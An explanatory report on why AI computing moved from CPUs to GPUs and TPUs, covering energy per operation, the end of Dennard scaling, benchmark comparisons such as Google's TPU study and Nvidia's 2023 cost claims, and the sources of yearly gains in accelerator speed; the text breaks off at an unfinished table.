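# Accelerated and General-Purpose Computing: How Changes in Hardware Affect the Compute Used for AI

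## What are general-purpose and accelerated computing, and why did AI change from one to the other?

General-purpose computing means running any program on a central processing unit (CPU), a chip that works through varied instructions mostly in sequence. Accelerated computing moves the heavy, repetitive part of a program to an accelerator, a second chip that does one class of work very fast. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first built to draw images for video games and which now does most of the computing in artificial intelligence (AI). Google designed its tensor processing unit (TPU) more narrowly for neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind modern AI. The CPU still runs the operating system, prepares data and launches the accelerator's jobs.

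*What Is Accelerated Computing?*, an explainer by Merritt for the GPU maker Nvidia, dates the first successful accelerators to the maths co-processors of around 1980 and the name "GPU" to Nvidia's GeForce 256 of 1999. In 2006 Nvidia launched CUDA, a programming system that let people write non-graphics programs for its GPUs. AI researchers took it up within a few years, and in 2012 a team in Toronto trained a neural network, AlexNet, on two gaming GPUs and won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. AI moved from CPUs to GPUs partly because of how CPUs use energy and partly because CPU performance began improving more slowly after about 2005.

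### How a CPU uses its energy and area

To add two numbers, a CPU has to fetch and decode an instruction, locate the numbers, find a free arithmetic unit and store the result, besides doing the addition itself. Fast CPUs also reorder instructions as they run and guess which ones come next. Roughly a quarter of the instructions in an ordinary program are branches, where the next step depends on an earlier result. The CPU starts work on the more likely path before that result arrives, and discards the work if the guess was wrong. On one set of standard test programs, an Intel Core i7 wasted 19% of its instructions this way.

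This machinery runs for every instruction and uses much more energy than the arithmetic. On an Arm A-15, a mobile processor core, an instruction that adds two 32-bit whole numbers takes over 250 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) on a 28-nanometre manufacturing process. The addition itself takes 0.063 pJ, about 1/4,000 of the total.

Moving data also uses energy. The usual reference, *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014), gives figures for a 45-nanometre process. One arithmetic operation on decimal numbers used 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules (pJ), depending on the operation and its precision. A read from cache, the small fast memory on the chip itself, used 10 to 100 pJ, and a 64-bit read from main memory, which sits on separate chips, used 1,300 to 2,600 pJ. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that in the same technology, a main-memory access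 uses 3,556 times as much energy as a 16-bit addition. A program that read every number from main memory would therefore use nearly all its energy moving data.

Smaller transistors have since cut the energy used for arithmetic, but not the energy used to access ordinary main memory. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) compares Horowitz's figures with Google's for a later TPU on a 7-nanometre process. The energy of a 32-bit operation on decimal numbers fell from 3.7 to 1.31 pJ, while that of a main-memory access stayed at 1,300 pJ, which is now about 990 times as much. The memory that manufacturers stack next to AI chips uses less energy than this, but still far more than the arithmetic.

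CPU designers respond with large caches, which take up much of the chip. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2018) compare the problem to running a car factory. A designer can use scarce floor space for more production lines (processor cores, which do more calculations at once) or for more parts storage (cache, which keeps the cores supplied). The right balance depends on the program. Because a CPU has to run all kinds of programs, its designers choose a balance that is decent for most of them but ideal for very few.

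### Why neural networks suit thousands of simple units

A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers x and produces a new list y. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs:

y_i = w_i1 × x_1 + w_i2 × x_2 + … + w_in × x_n

The network learns the weights w, which form a table, or matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications and almost as many additions for each example it processes. When the layer processes several examples at once, their inputs also form a matrix, and the layer multiplies one matrix by the other. The backward pass of training, which computes how to adjust each weight, also consists mostly of matrix multiplications. The remaining steps, such as applying a simple nonlinear function to each output, account for little of the arithmetic.

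Thompson and Spanuth's 2019 brief, *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, lists four properties that make a calculation suit a specialised chip: much of it can run in parallel, its steps are stable and regular, it needs few memory accesses, and it tolerates low precision. Matrix multiplication in neural networks has all four. No output depends on any other output of the same layer, so thousands of units can work at once. There are no branches to predict, and the order of the work is known before it starts, so the chip doesn't need to reorder instructions as it runs. By contrast, an expert interviewed for the brief said that a specialised database processor would be very useful, but that database calculations fit such hardware poorly.

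Moving data to and from memory takes less energy per operation when each number is reused many times. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes about 2 billion operations on 3 million numbers, counting the result, so each number is used in about 670 operations. Moving a 32-bit number to or from main memory takes about 650 pJ at Horowitz's lower figure. This adds about 1 pJ to each operation, less than the 3.7 pJ of a 32-bit multiplication, if the chip has room to hold the matrices while it works. If a neural network instead handles one input at a time, each weight is used in only two operations, and moving it adds about 325 pJ to each. Operators group users' requests into batches largely for this reason. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of accelerators, reports that memory traffic frequently uses more energy than arithmetic even on GPUs, especially in programs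 that do few operations per byte.

Accelerators are designed around these properties. Google's first TPU, in service since 2015, had a grid of 256 by 256 units (65,536 in all) that each did one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, controlled by very few instructions. Nvidia's V100 GPU had a matrix instruction that performed 128 operations, which spread the overhead of one instruction over all of them. The journal version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) compares a typical GPU with a typical CPU. The GPU's clock runs at about a third of the CPU's speed, but it does about 100 times as many calculations in each tick. It can also move five to ten times as much data per second from memory, though it takes longer to get the first item. This makes GPUs excellent for work that software can plan in advance and bad for other work.

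### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and the stall

Chip designers knew long before 2005 that specialized hardware was faster, but it was a poor purchase for most users because CPUs were improving so quickly.

Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, which he put at one year in 1965 and revised to two years in 1975. More transistors do not by themselves make a faster chip, since each one uses power and gives off heat. In the 1970s, Robert Dennard of IBM showed that a chip can hold more and faster transistors without drawing more power if their voltage falls in proportion to their size, a relationship engineers call Dennard scaling. If every dimension of a transistor shrinks by 30% and its voltage falls by 30%, its area halves, so twice as many fit, and each switches about 1.4 times as fast. The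 energy of each switch varies with size times voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34% of its original value. Multiplying by the faster clock gives half the power per transistor, so a chip with twice as many transistors draws the same power as before and does far more work.

This scaling ended around 2005. As a transistor's voltage falls, the current that leaks through it in the "off" state rises steeply, and designers could not lower the voltage much further. With the voltage fixed, the same 30% shrink cuts the energy of each switch only to 70% of its previous value. The faster clock cancels that gain, so twice as many transistors draw twice the power. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but had to hold the clock down. Intel's chips went from 25 MHz in 1985 to 3 GHz in 2002, but had reached only about 4 GHz by 2018; at the earlier rate of growth, they would have reached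 about 270 GHz. Yearly gains in the speed of a single processor fell from about 52% before 2003 to about 4% in 2015–2018. Horowitz concluded that power had replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on performance, and that further gains would need specialised computing engines.

The industry first tried putting several CPU cores on one chip. That helps only where a program can divide its work, and even then a limit applies which the computer designer Gene Amdahl described in 1967. If a share p of a program's running time speeds up by a factor s, and the rest does not, the whole program speeds up by

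S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If an accelerator does 95% of a job 100 times faster, then S = 1/(0.05 + 0.0095), or about 17. The remaining 5% then takes up 84% of the running time, and the accelerator is idle throughout it if the two parts run one after the other. An accelerator ten times faster, with s = 1,000, would raise S only to 19.6, and no accelerator could raise it above 20. Moving more of the job to the accelerator helps much more: with p at 99% and s still at 100, S is about 50. Amdahl's law applies to both extra CPU cores and accelerators, but matrix work is such a large share of a neural network's computation that p is close to one.

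Computers usually fall well short of their peak speed because processors wait for memory and for each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, cites estimates of 5% to 20% for common supercomputing work and 20% to 70% for training AI models.

### When a user leaves general-purpose chips

Thompson and Spanuth explain the timing of the switch by its economics. A specialised chip gives its buyer a one-time jump in speed, at a high fixed cost that few buyers share. They put the cost of producing one with leading-edge technology at about $80 million in 2018, which is $80 a chip over a million chips and over $5,000 a chip over 15,000. The alternative is to buy ordinary chips and replace them every few years with better ones. Let P_s be the speed of the special chip, P_u the present speed of an ordinary one,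 r the rate at which ordinary chips improve, and T the period over which the two courses cost the same. The special chip is the better purchase if it does more work over that period:

P_s × T > P_u × (e^(rT) − 1) / r

If T is ten years and ordinary chips improve by 48% a year, the specialised chip must be almost 13 times as fast to break even. If they improve by 8% a year, 1.5 times is enough. T is longer when the specialised chip has fewer buyers, because each buyer pays a larger share of the fixed cost, and the same money would buy a longer series of ordinary chips. Thompson and Spanuth use this relationship to calculate how many chips a maker must produce before specialisation pays.

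| Speed advantage of the special chip | Chips needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed if CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |

The two rates come from US price statistics for CPUs before 2004 and in 2008–2013, and measure growth in performance per dollar. The lower rate is less certain because it depends on how well the statisticians adjusted prices for quality. If they missed some of the improvement, the true threshold in the right-hand column is higher. The conclusion that improvement slowed does not depend on this adjustment, because direct measurements also show slower growth in the speed of single processors.

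In their working paper, Thompson and Spanuth contrast this with electric motors, which became specialized. In 1917, a sewing machine with its own electric motor cost $35, or 28% of an average household's monthly income, and the Hamilton Beach company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive several appliances. No motor became both powerful and cheap, so manufacturers ended up building a different motor into each appliance. They argue that computers would also have become specialized much earlier if CPUs had not improved so fast.

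Switching to GPUs was easier for AI researchers to justify than the table implies, because graphics customers had already paid the fixed cost. According to Merritt, Nvidia had shipped 500 million GPUs by 2006, mostly for graphics. Researchers only had to rewrite their programs for a chip that sales to gamers had already made cheap. The TPU fits the table better because it is a chip for one kind of work, and Google runs enough neural networks to spread the design cost over its own machines.

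### Operations, dollars, chips and joules

The standard unit for AI work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal ("floating-point") numbers. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs a chip does each second, and compute is the total number a job takes. Developers use compute in training, when they fit a model's weights to data, and in inference, when they run the finished model for users. Language models read and write in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word, and most providers bill inference by the token.

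The amount of work in a FLOP depends on the number format. FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits per number. Shorter formats need less silicon, memory and energy, but they round more coarsely. Neural networks work well despite the coarser rounding, though training usually needs more precision than inference. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU that analysts often use as a reference point, has a peak of 495 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 on its matrix units and 990 trillion in FP16, according to Epoch AI. Comparing an older chip's FP32 speed with a newer chip's FP16 speed therefore overstates progress. At the FP16 peak, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 about 320 years. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about a month.

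Developers use so much compute because of scaling, the tendency of models to improve when trained with more compute and data. Epoch AI attributes the last decade's progress largely to growth in compute, but gives better hardware only a modest role because most of that growth came from buying more chips. Thompson and Spanuth hold that without faster hardware, deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) would still be making little progress. These claims are compatible because Epoch AI is describing the yearly improvement of accelerators after AI had moved to them, while Thompson and Spanuth mean the jump from CPUs, which made the large purchases worth considering at all.

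Cheaper computing can change the number of operations performed, the money spent, the number of chips in use and the electricity consumed. Three properties of the hardware connect these totals. Price-performance is the operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, energy efficiency is the operations performed per joule, and speed per chip, after allowing for utilisation, determines how many chips a given job needs. If a new chip is three times as fast as the old one, costs twice as much and draws one and a half times the power, price-performance rises by half and energy efficiency doubles. The effect on the totals depends on how many more operations people then choose to run, as the table shows for chips that work the same hours at the same utilisation.

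| Operations, against before | Chips | Dollars spent on chips | Joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 0.33 times | 0.67 times | 0.5 times |
| doubled | 0.67 times | 1.33 times | the same |
| quadrupled | 1.33 times | 2.67 times | doubled |

In the middle row, the owner runs a third fewer chips, spends a third more on them in total and uses the same amount of electricity. The industry would therefore appear to be shrinking if measured only by chip count, but growing if measured only by spending. Analysts often avoid the mistake of counting only chips by using H100-equivalents, which state any chip's speed as a multiple of the H100's. That unit measures capacity to perform operations, so in the middle row it would show a doubling even though the number of physical chips fell.

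## How much cheaper does an accelerator make the same AI work?

Published comparisons of accelerators with CPUs range from no gain to a claimed 1,000-fold gain. The chips account for only part of that spread, because researchers also differ in whether they measure time, dollars or joules, whether they count the chip alone or the whole server, and how carefully they tune the CPU code. A 2008 GPU multiplied matrices about four times as fast as a CPU running well-tuned code. Google's first TPU did roughly 5 to 34 times as much work per watt as a CPU server, counting the power of the whole machine. Nvidia claims that its 2023 GPUs cut the cost of training a language model by a factor of 25 to 44.

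### The first GPU results and Intel's reply

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), the Stanford researchers Raina, Madhavan and Ng made one of the early measurements of how much a graphics processor speeds up neural network training. They trained deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered network that learns from unlabelled data, on a GeForce GTX 280, an Nvidia gaming card, and on the same computer's dual-core CPU, which ran a highly optimised library for matrix arithmetic. They measured the seconds needed to process a million training examples, including the time spent copying data to and from the card.

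| Weights in the layer | Dual-core CPU | GPU | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 497 s | 39 s | 12.9 times |
| 4.2 million | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 times |
| 37 million | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 times |
| 45 million | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 times |

For the largest layer, the CPU needed about 35 hours and the GPU 29 minutes. The speedup grew with layer size mostly because the CPU became slower per weight. Between the smallest layer and the largest, the CPU's time per weight more than tripled, while the GPU's fell by about 40%. Raina and colleagues attribute the growing speedup to larger matrices, which give the GPU more to do in parallel, but that explains only part of it.

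The GPU sped up other kinds of work less. Networks in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image ran about 10 times faster, because they break the work into many small matrices. Sparse coding, which describes each image as a combination of a few learned patterns, ran 5 to 15 times faster than in a Matlab program.

Copying data slowed the work considerably. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, including copying, and Raina and colleagues attributed only 0.5% of that time to computing. The true share must have been higher, because the 2 billion operations would take at least 2 milliseconds at the card's peak of 933 billion FLOP/s. Still, copying clearly took most of the time. They reduced it by keeping the weights on the card throughout training and sending the examples over in large groups.

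Intel, which sold the CPUs that had been slower in such comparisons, replied a year later. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) compared the same model of GPU with a quad-core Intel Core i7-960, using code tuned for each, on 14 short routines from scientific computing, finance, databases and graphics. On average the GPU was 2.5 times as fast. It was slower than the CPU at sorting and at one step of a physics simulation, but 14.9 times as fast at detecting collisions between objects, where it could use circuits built for graphics. At matrix multiplication, the most important routine for neural networks, the GPU reached 364 billion FLOP/s, 3.9 times the CPU's 94 billion.

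Earlier papers claimed that GPUs were 10 to 1,000 times as fast as CPUs, but many compared tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code. One reported that a GPU simulated fluid flow 114 times as fast as a CPU. Lee and colleagues rewrote the CPU program to use all the cores, process several numbers with each instruction and read memory in a better order, which shrank the gap to 5 times. Memory speed then limited both processors, and the GPU could read 141 gigabytes per second while the CPU could read 32.

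The same model of GPU was thus 73 times faster than a CPU in one paper and 4 times faster in the other. A rough count of operations helps to explain the difference. The Stanford training method passes over the weights five times for each example, with one multiplication and one addition per weight each time. For the 45-million-weight layer, a million examples take about 450 trillion FLOP. The Stanford GPU therefore ran at about 260 billion FLOP/s, some 70% of the speed that Intel's team measured for matrix multiplication. The Stanford CPU ran at about 3.6 billion FLOP/s, under 4% of the speed Intel's team measured on theirs. Intel's CPU had twice as many cores at nearly the same clock speed, which explains a factor of two. The remaining factor of about 13 suggests that the Stanford program made poor use of its CPU on large layers, even though it used a good library.

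Intel's comparison is biased in both directions. The blogger mrb, in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, objected that the GTX 280 was already two years old while the Core i7-960 was recent. The objection is fair for the figure of 2.5, which a newer GPU would have raised, but it does little to support the claims of 70 or 100 times, since the Stanford team had used the same GPU. Lee and colleagues also favored the GPU by leaving out the time for copying data to the card, and they call their GPU results an upper bound for real applications. Neither paper measured energy use or cost in dollars.

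### Sixteen thousand CPU cores against twelve GPUs

Two later studies compared whole clusters. At Google, Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion weights on 10 million still images from YouTube videos (*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, 2011). Although the images were unlabelled, one unit learned to respond to human faces. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. The software trained five copies of the network at once, each split across 169 machines, and the copies exchanged updates through a central set of servers.

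Coates, Huval and colleagues at Stanford and Nvidia then trained a network of that size in a couple of days on three machines, each with four GTX 680 gaming GPUs, as described in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013). ("COTS HPC" stands for commodity off-the-shelf high-performance computing.) They repeated the face experiment with a network of 1.8 billion weights, and its best unit told faces from other images with 88% accuracy, compared with 82% for Google's best unit on a similar test. With 16 machines, they trained a network of 11 billion weights in about three days, though its best units did slightly worse than those of the smaller network.

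Google used 333 times as many machines as Coates and colleagues and about 500 times as many machine-days, but a GPU is not hundreds of times faster than a CPU. Lee and colleagues give the Core i7-960 a peak of about 26 billion FLOP/s per core. If Google's cores were similar, its cluster had a peak of around 410 trillion FLOP/s, against about 12 trillion for the 12 GPUs. Over the length of each run, Google had some 50 times as much peak arithmetic available as Coates and colleagues did. Most of that capacity must have sat idle, or Google's training procedure must have needed many more operations, or both.

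Communication probably explains much of the waiting. Coates and colleagues calculated that one of their GPUs could compute the updates for 250 million weights in milliseconds per image, but that sending those updates to another machine would take at least 8 seconds over ordinary office networking. They bought InfiniBand, a much faster network used in supercomputers, and divided the work among few enough machines to avoid overloading it. They also had to tune the GPU code, because their first version reached only 300 billion FLOP/s on GPUs with a peak above 1,000 billion. They then redesigned the neural network so that groups of units looked at the same patch of the image. This turned the calculation into ordinary matrix multiplications and raised the speed to between 700 and 885 billion FLOP/s.

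The two runs also differed in their training algorithms and exact network layout, so they did not do identical work. Coates and colleagues describe their expense as drastically lower than Google's, which is surely right, but they published no prices or power readings. A machine with four GPUs costs more and draws more power than one with only CPUs, so cost and energy use must have fallen by a smaller factor than the number of machines.

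### Google's TPU in production

In 2013, Google's engineers projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition networks on CPUs. In response, Google designed the TPU and deployed it 15 months later. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compared the chip with the Intel Haswell CPUs and Nvidia K80 GPUs that Google installed in the same period. The tests ran six networks that represented 95% of the company's inference demand. The study is unusual because it used real production programs and applied the response-time limits they had to meet.

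Per die (a single piece of silicon; a K80 card has two), the TPU was on average 14.5 times as fast as the CPU with all six networks weighted equally, and 29.2 times as fast with them weighted by how much Google used each one. The GPU was only 1.1 and 1.9 times as fast as the CPU on the same averages. On individual networks, the TPU ranged from 1.2 times as fast as the CPU, on a language network, to 71 times as fast, on an image network. The GPU was slower than the CPU on two of the six.

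The response-time limit reduced the GPU's performance. For the first of the six networks, 99% of requests had to get an answer within 7 milliseconds. Larger batches make better use of a chip, but each user waits longer for the batch to finish.

| Chip | Requests per second within the limit, or very near it | Highest rate with larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | 5,482 | 13,194 |
| GPU | 13,461 | 36,465 |
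| TPU | 225,000 | 280,000 |

The TPU is 41 times as fast as the CPU in the first column and 21 times as fast in the second. Compared with the GPU, it is 17 times as fast in the first column and 8 times as fast in the second. A service that can wait, such as one that processes stored photographs overnight, would therefore get about half the speedup of a service that answers people live.

Memory held the TPU back. A simple rule, which engineers call the roofline model, gives the highest speed a chip can reach on a job:

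speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory speed × operations per byte read)

The TPU's peak was 92 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, but it could read weights at only 34 GB/s. In the first network, each weight takes one byte and is used for 200 multiplications and 200 additions in a batch of 200 requests. Memory therefore limited the speed to 34 billion × 400, or 13.6 trillion operations per second. The chip reached 12.3 trillion, about 13% of its peak. Memory bandwidth limited four of the six networks, and Jouppi and colleagues estimated that giving the TPU the K80's memory would have made the chip itself 2.6 to 3.9 times as fast.

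Google would not publish what it paid for chips, so Jouppi and colleagues used power as a stand-in for cost. The work done per watt depends on whether the power figure includes the host, the ordinary server that the accelerators plug into. Google's CPU server held two CPUs and was rated at 504 watts. Adding four TPUs raised the rating to 861 watts. Each TPU die was 29.2 times as fast as a CPU die, so four TPUs did 58 times the work of two CPUs for 1.7 times the power, or 34 times as much work per watt. Counting only the 357 watts that the TPUs added, the figure rises above 80. The K80 gets 2.1 times as much work per watt as the CPU with the host included and 2.9 times without it. The paper's headline figure of 30 to 80 times per watt leaves the host out.

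### Nvidia's 2023 slide

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the best-known claim about dollar costs at the Computex trade show in 2023, with the slogan that customers who buy more save more. The trade publication AI Business reported his four cases for training a large language model. The last two columns below show its figures divided by the number of models.

| Purchase | Servers | Energy | Models trained | Dollars per model | Energy per model |
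|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million of CPU servers | 960 | 11 GWh | 1 | $10 million | 11 GWh |
| $0.4 million of GPU servers | 2 | 0.13 GWh | 1 | $400,000 | 0.13 GWh |
| $10 million of GPU servers | 48 | 3.2 GWh | 44 | $227,000 | 0.073 GWh |
| $34 million of GPU servers | 172 | 11 GWh | 150 | $227,000 | 0.073 GWh |

(A gigawatt-hour, GWh, is a million kilowatt-hours.) The second row gives a saving of 25 times in dollars and about 85 times in energy, while the third and fourth rows give 44 and about 150 times. The gap may arise because each server in the third row trains only 0.92 of a model, so a customer who wants exactly one model has to buy two servers. The energy per server is almost the same in all three GPU cases, which suggests that the slide's figures include both servers running for the full period. If so, the second row's savings are lower because a small buyer has spare capacity,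 and 44 and 150 are the figures for the hardware itself.

A GPU server costs about $200,000, some 20 times as much as a CPU server, and uses about six times as much energy over the period. It does about 880 times the work, so it does about 44 times as much work per dollar. The saving per model does not grow with the size of the order, since a model costs $227,000 whether the customer spends $10 million or $34 million. A customer who moves from the first row to the last trains 150 times as many models, spends 3.4 times as much money and uses the same amount of electricity.

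The report of the slide leaves out several things a buyer would want to know, including the model, the CPU, the number format and whether anyone had tuned the CPU program. Lee and colleagues showed that tuning alone can change a ratio by a factor of 10 or more. It is also unclear whether the $10 million covers networking, buildings and cooling. Electricity has little effect on the ratio. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 11 GWh costs $1.1 million, and including electricity raises the ratio only from 44 to about 47.

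The CPU baseline also makes the saving look larger than most customers would have seen. By 2023, companies had been training language models on GPUs and TPUs for years, so few customers would have been choosing between new GPUs and 960 CPU servers. For most, the realistic alternative was an older or rival accelerator, against which the saving would be far smaller. The figure of 44 is best read as an estimate of the total advantage accelerators had built up over CPUs by 2023, made by a company with an interest in a large number.

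Nvidia has also published lower figures. In an Nvidia explainer, Merritt writes that GPUs are 20 times as energy-efficient as CPUs for AI inference, without specifying the chips or the model. Merritt also reports that on the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency, machines with Nvidia GPUs are five times as efficient as those without. The ranking measures whole machines on a standard linear algebra problem, and owners have good reason to tune their programs whichever chips they use. The fivefold difference in energy efficiency is close to the difference in speed that Lee and colleagues found for matrix work.

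### When a CPU is enough for a language model

The roofline rule also applies to today's language models, which are newer than the hardware measurements above. A small model with 7 billion weights in FP16 occupies 14 gigabytes. To write one token for one user, the chip must read every weight once and do about 14 billion operations. This example assumes that a server CPU reads memory at 300 GB/s and a data-centre GPU at 3,000 GB/s, which are roughly right for chips sold in 2023. It also assumes a peak of 10 trillion FLOP/s for the CPU and 990 trillion for the GPU, the H100's figure.

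For a single user, memory limits the speed of both chips. The CPU can generate at most 21 tokens per second and the GPU at most 214, about 10 times as many. The CPU's speed is already faster than most people read, so the GPU's extra speed has little value for one person's chat assistant. A model with 1 billion weights could reach 150 tokens per second on the same CPU.

With many users, the chip reads the weights once and uses them for the whole batch. The CPU reaches its arithmetic limit of about 700 tokens per second with about 33 users. The GPU keeps gaining until it has about 330 users, when it can in principle generate about 70,000 tokens per second. Serving more users thus raises the ratio between the two chips to 100, with no change in hardware. Real systems fall short of these limits, partly because the chip also has to store and read the text of every conversation. Some newer server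 CPUs contain matrix units, which raise their arithmetic limit and narrow the gap at large batch sizes.

Whether a CPU is competitive therefore depends on demand as much as on the size of the model. A company with a few dozen requests an hour may already own a CPU server that is idle most of the day, so a GPU would be a large expense for capacity the company cannot fill. Accelerators can also waste power at low load. Jouppi and colleagues found that at 10% load on one image network, the TPU still drew 88% of its full power, against 66% for the K80 GPU and 56% for the CPU. Large providers can combine requests from millions of users into full batches, which makes the ratios of 20 or more plausible for them.

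### One chip, ratios from 5 to 196

The TPU study shows how much the choice of accounting can change a ratio when the chips and networks stay the same. Jouppi and colleagues ran the networks in floating-point arithmetic on the CPU and in 8-bit whole numbers on the TPU. They had an 8-bit CPU version of only one network, which ran about 3.5 times faster than the floating-point version, and they estimated the results if the other five gained as much. The table gives the TPU's work per watt as a multiple of the CPU's. The last two rows describe a version of the chip that Google did not build.

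| Accounting | All six networks equal | Weighted by Google's use |
|---|---|---|
| TPU's added power only | 41 | 83 |
| Whole server | 17 | 34 |
| TPU's added power only, 8-bit CPU code | 12 | 24 |
| Whole server, 8-bit CPU code | 5 | 10 |
| Whole server, TPU with the K80's memory | 31 | 86 |
| TPU's added power only, with the K80's memory | 69 | 196 |

The fourth row, which does not appear in the study, applies the same factor of 3.5 to the second row. This is the strictest comparison, and the TPU is still at least five times ahead. However, the row assumes that one network's gain carries over to the rest, which may not be true.

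The right row depends on the purpose. Google already owned servers that it could plug TPUs into, so it justified the project by the power that the TPUs added. A company building a new data centre also has to pay for the hosts, so it should use the whole-server figures. Someone estimating how much electricity a switch from CPUs would save needs the whole-server figures too, but must also estimate how well the old CPU programs ran. If those programs were badly written, better software could have delivered some of the savings without new chips.

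## Where do the yearly gains in AI chips come from, and can they continue?

By Nvidia's count, its data-centre GPUs became about a thousand times faster at running neural networks between 2012 and 2022. Most of that gain came from changes that designers can make only once or a few times, such as storing each number in 8 bits instead of 32. With the number format held fixed, AI chips have become about 36% faster each year. That trend has continued through 2026, but Nvidia now sustains it largely by having each chip draw more power.

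### Dally's thousandfold

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, plotted the peak inference speed of a single Nvidia GPU in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). It rose from 3.94 trillion operations per second for the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion for the H100. People in the industry call the trend Huang's Law, after Nvidia's chief executive, a name that NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang’s Law* credits to IEEE Spectrum. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Dally added the B200, a GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at 20,000 trillion, which made the rise 5,000 times in 12 years. He split both increases into factors that multiply together.

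| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Can it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 | Perhaps once more, in part |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | Hardly at all |
| Finer manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 | Yes, slowly |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 | Unclear, since few developers use it |
| Larger chips | – | 2 | Yes, but the buyer pays for the silicon |

Shorter number formats contributed the most to these gains. Halving the length of a number more than halves the work of multiplying it, because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. In the 45-nanometre figures that Dally uses, one multiplication and one addition together take 4.6 pJ in FP32 and 0.23 pJ in 8-bit integers, a factor of 20. An FP32 multiplier also takes up 27 times the area of an 8-bit one. The chart shows the K20X's speed in FP32 and the H100's in 8-bit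 numbers, so it compares different operations. Blackwell already supports 4-bit numbers, which can represent only 16 different values.

Matrix instructions spread the fixed energy of an instruction, about 30 pJ in Dally's figures, over many operations. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5 pJ, so an instruction that does only one has an overhead of 20 times the arithmetic energy. A matrix instruction that does 64 at once uses 110 pJ for arithmetic, which lowers the total per operation from 31.5 pJ to about 2.2 pJ. This is a 14-fold reduction, close to Dally's 12.5. The overhead of the 8-bit matrix instruction is only 16% of its arithmetic energy, so a chip with no instructions would save about a seventh of the total energy.

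Manufacturing contributed surprisingly little. Moving from a 28-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one gave a factor of 2.5, and the 4-nanometre process raised the total to 3. Dally counts the gain from the B200's size separately because the B200 joins two dies in one package, each as large as the printing equipment can make. This doubles the speed per GPU without making each operation cheaper.

The last factor is mostly theoretical. Since the A100 in 2020, Nvidia's GPUs have been able to skip two of every four weights if a developer has set them to zero. This requires pruning and retraining the model, which nobody did, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis by Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Without this factor, the thousandfold rise is 500-fold. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, instead skips small intermediate values while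 the model runs, so developers don't need to retrain. Ibarra and colleagues noted in July 2026 that Nvidia had published no data on how much this reduces accuracy.

### Why Epoch AI's trends are slower

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 accelerators released from 2010 to 2023 and found that their FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024) found the same rate for 16-bit numbers, 36% a year, which compounds to 22 times over a decade. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reported the yearly gain in energy efficiency, and Epoch AI put the gain in cost-effectiveness at 30% a year when it launched its hardware database.

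The two accounts are consistent once the gains from shorter number formats are counted separately. The K20X did 3.94 trillion FP32 operations per second and the H100 does 67 trillion on its ordinary units, 17 times as many, which is close to Epoch AI's trend. The H100 also has dedicated matrix units that do 8-bit operations about 30 times as fast as its ordinary units do FP32. Skipping zeros doubles the peak speed again, for a total gain of about 1,000 times (17 × 30 × 2). Typical accelerators gain less from short formats than the H100 does. On average, they run 16-bit matrix work 8 times as fast as FP32, 8-bit work 13 times as fast and 4-bit work 18 times as fast.

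This split differs from Dally's, which attributes a factor of 200 to formats and instructions together, compared with 30 by Epoch AI's measure. Dally's individual factors are rougher than his total, because his slides contain no derivation and there is no unique way to divide the total when designers can use additional transistors for either ordinary units or matrix units.

The chips released since then show the same pattern. The table compares the H100, from 2022, with Rubin, from 2026, using Nvidia's published speeds for calculations that don't skip zeros. The last column also adjusts for power, which rose from 700 watts to 2,300 watts according to *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, a report by the German hardware site Hardwareluxx.

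| Number format | H100 (trillion per second) | Rubin (trillion per second) | Speed | Yearly gain in speed | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
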